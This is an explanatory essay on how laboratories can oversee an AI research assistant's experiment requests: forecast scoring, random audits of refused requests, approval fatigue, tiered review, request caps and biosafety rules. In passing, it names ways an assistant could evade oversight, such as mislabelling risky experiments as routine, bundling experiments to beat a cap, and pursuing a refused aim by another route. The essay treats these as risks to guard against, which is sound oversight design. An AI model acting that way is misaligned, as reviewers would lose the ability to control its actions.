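Comparing the assistant's forecast with the independent judge's on the same experiment mostly fixes this. If both give 0.95, the assistant gains nothing. If the assistant correctly gives 0.8 when the judge gives 0.5, its expected score is 0.16 against the judge's 0.25, where lower is better. The comparison rewards the assistant for knowing something the judge doesn't, even if that knowledge is useless. So the laboratory should also record whether each result changed what it did next, as the assistant had said it might.

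### Run some of the experiments that lost

A laboratory that runs only its top-ranked requests can't find out whether its ranking is any good. It can reserve perhaps one slot in ten for other experiments: some that ranked low, some drawn at random from all the requests, and some that people chose without seeing the assistant's list. The studies of AI-proposed drugs mostly lacked these comparisons.

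A random number generator should choose which refused requests to run as audits, because a reviewer would probably pick ones they almost approved. The executor shouldn't know which experiments are audits, or they may take less care over them. Every request needs a registered prediction before anyone approves or refuses it, so that the audits also produce scores for refused requests.

Suppose a laboratory refuses 200 requests in a year, runs ten of them at random, and finds that two change a decision. The best estimate is that 40 of the 200 would have changed one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 111, so one year of audits gives a very imprecise estimate. After three years at the same rate, six of 30 audited requests would have changed a decision, and the interval would be 8% to 39% of refused requests. If half of the laboratory's approved experiments had changed a decision,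 it could then be confident that the ranking helped.

Auditing is the most expensive of the checks, because most audited experiments will probably be worth less than the ones they replaced. Small laboratories may need to pool their results. The draw should exclude experiments that are dangerous, use animals or people, or consume irreplaceable samples. The audits therefore can't show how good the ranking is for those requests, where a mistake would matter most.

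### Ask people less often

Every check that relies on a person gets weaker if that person sees too many requests. The best figures come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts.

Most of the prompts probably deserved approval, so that figure alone isn't alarming. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% of them refused, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A separate model that automatically checks commands blocked 89% of the dangerous ones.

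Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with that model, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. But the decline during a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

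People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its individual permission requests, though this may be because plans contain more to object to. Still, a laboratory would do well to approve short plans instead of individual steps.

A laboratory's approval screen should state the effect of a request, such as "uses three of the eight frozen tubes", as well as the name of the protocol. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent do everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect.

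#### Rules that settle the question

Rules set in advance can reduce the number of decisions people have to make, but only if the rules settle some cases themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action. Another first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

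The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by 20 percentage points. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, people approved 133.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that relies less on judgments made on the spot. Software blocks forbidden actions, then approves low-risk ones, and people review only the rest. The system sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. A laboratory might use a similar system to check requests.

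| Kind of request | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, safe and easy to repeat | Light scattering on enzyme from the fridge | Software, within a total limit that people have set |
| Moderate cost or scarce material | A gel that uses three of eight frozen tubes | One reviewer, with a second estimate of the value |
| High cost or an important step that nobody can undo | A test on the last vial of a patient's cells | Two reviewers, who also inspect the logs |
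| Dangerous agents, animals or people | A drug test in mice | The relevant committee as well as the reviewers |
| Forbidden | Making a dangerous virus spread more easily | Nobody |

The strictest row that fits any part of a request should apply to the whole request. Sorting requests correctly is the hard part. If the assistant does the sorting, it can avoid scrutiny by labeling a risky experiment as routine, so the software should sort requests using the list of materials and steps.

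#### A cap on requests

A laboratory can also limit how many requests an assistant sends to people, for example to five a week. If each takes half an hour to review, people spend two and a half hours a week on them, and the assistant has a reason not to send weak ideas. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) similarly accepts only six applications a year from one principal investigator, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of changes to research rules. NIH also doesn't regard applications that AI has substantially developed as the applicant's original ideas.

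Without a cap, AI can create more work for people than it saves. *From Overload to Insights* (Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent designed for European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany that visiting scientists use. The agent must ask for human approval before taking sensitive actions. The facility's data analysts worried that it would add to their work, because visitors would bring them problems in code that the AI had written.

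If the number of requests is capped, an assistant may combine four experiments into one request, so the cap should also cover the total number and cost of experiments. Calls for help with a leak or a jammed machine shouldn't count towards it.

Agents also tend to look for another way to reach the same goal after a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permissions and then couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the boundary. Reviewers should therefore state whether they object to the method or to the whole aim, and software should compare each new request with those already refused.

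Finally, the laboratory can measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally slipping in a request with a known fault, as Anthropic did in its experiment. If reviewers keep approving these requests, they are probably seeing too many requests overall. Someone has to make sure the faulty requests are never carried out.

### Experiments that need a committee

A laboratory's own reviewers can't authorise every experiment. In the United States, institutional biosafety committees oversee work with genetically modified organisms, animal care and use committees oversee animal experiments, and institutional review boards oversee research on people. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes these bodies as the three pillars of institutional oversight. Experiments in these areas need the relevant committee's approval whether a person or an AI proposed them.

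The rules for dangerous biology are changing. The table shows how they stood in late November 2026, mainly for institutions that receive federal money.

| Area | Rule in force | What is due to change |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | The NIH Guidelines, which require a registered biosafety committee | A draft policy would extend oversight to other hazards, such as unmodified disease-causing agents and toxins |
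| Research that makes a biological agent more dangerous | No federal funding for dangerous work, and a pause on work that might qualify | Independent review of the uncertain cases |
| Buying synthetic DNA and RNA | Existing screening requirements | From July 13, 2027, purchases only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy |

The draft policy is not yet binding. Public comments closed on October 19, and Harvard Medical School lists it as still under consideration. For now, institutions must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and certain exposures immediately, according to a table of the proposed changes in NIH (2026).

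The ban on funding comes from the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20. According to ASPR's official summary, which has the same title, the policy replaces a 2024 policy on research that people could misuse. The new policy covers dangerous gain-of-function research, which includes making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, when this could have serious consequences for society.

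The policy generally doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even on new forms of biological agents. But it applies as soon as a proposal includes plans to make or modify such an agent and the work meets, or might meet, the definition of dangerous research. The policy could therefore start to apply when an AI research assistant asks a laboratory to make an agent it has designed.

A person has to decide whether the work meets the definition. The principal investigator must attest to the answer in writing, and the institution must certify the application. Neither can simply pass on the assistant's list of hazards. If the work might qualify, an institutional panel of at least five people assesses it, and an independent national body then reviews it before the work can receive federal funding. Each year, that body may also audit up to 25% of the statements that research is not dangerous,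 which is the same idea as running some refused requests.

The new system isn't fully working yet. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 120 days, which ended in mid-November. According to Harvard Medical School's list, research NIH has identified as possibly dangerous remains paused until NIH sets its own requirements. An assistant's request for such work currently has to wait, however good it is.

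Committee approval doesn't mean an experiment is worth doing, so the laboratory still has to do its own checks. Approval covers only what the committee reviewed. If an assistant suggests a higher dose halfway through an animal study, the laboratory has to ask the committee before making a significant change like that.

### The gel request from start to finish

Suppose the biochemist has not yet given the assistant the standing allowance described earlier. The gel costs only $100, but it uses three of the eight frozen tubes, so software sends the request to one reviewer. The gel doesn't need committee review because the work involves purified protein and no living organisms.

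The biochemist reads the observations and the design, with the assistant's numbers hidden, and gives the protease a probability of 0.6, oxidation 0.25 and clumping 0.15. They also check the stakes and find that a supplier sells the same enzyme for $1,500, so the right remedy is worth $1,500, not the $2,000 in the request. A model from another developer, given only the registered design, assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the protease, oxidation and clumping respectively.

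The table gives the net value of each test with the corrected stakes.

| Test | Assistant's probabilities | Biochemist's | Separate model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gel | $350 | $275 | $200 |
| Light scattering | $250 | $175 | $100 |
| Mass spectrometry | $150 | $0 | −$150 |

The three sets of probabilities differ, but the gel comes first in all of them. The biochemist then opens the log to check the claim that activity fell by 95%. The assistant had run the analysis twice, and the repeat with fresh reagents gave 91%. The request should have included both figures, but the difference doesn't affect the decision.

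Next, the biochemist reads the assistant's argument against its own request, which is that the laboratory could add protease inhibitors without a test. They approve the gel anyway and write: "If it's negative, we'll stop blaming a protease. I think there's a 40% chance of that." They also approve light scattering in case the gel is negative, so the assistant won't have to ask again. The review has taken 20 minutes, or about $17 at the technician's rate. If the biochemist had refused, the request would have entered the audit draw with the other refused requests, with a 1 in 20 chance of being carried out.

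The technician runs the gel and compares it with the threshold in the request. The overnight tubes contain as much intact enzyme as the frozen ones, and the trypsin tube shows fragments, as it should, so the result is negative. The assistant had given a positive result a probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.25. The biochemist scores 0.36 and the separate model 0.49. One result isn't enough to tell which of them forecasts best, so all three scores go into the record.

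Before the light scattering measurement, the assistant records a probability of 0.4 that the measurement will show clumps. It shows none, and the biochemist treats the enzyme for oxidation. The gel is recorded as having changed the decision, because without it the biochemist would have added inhibitors.
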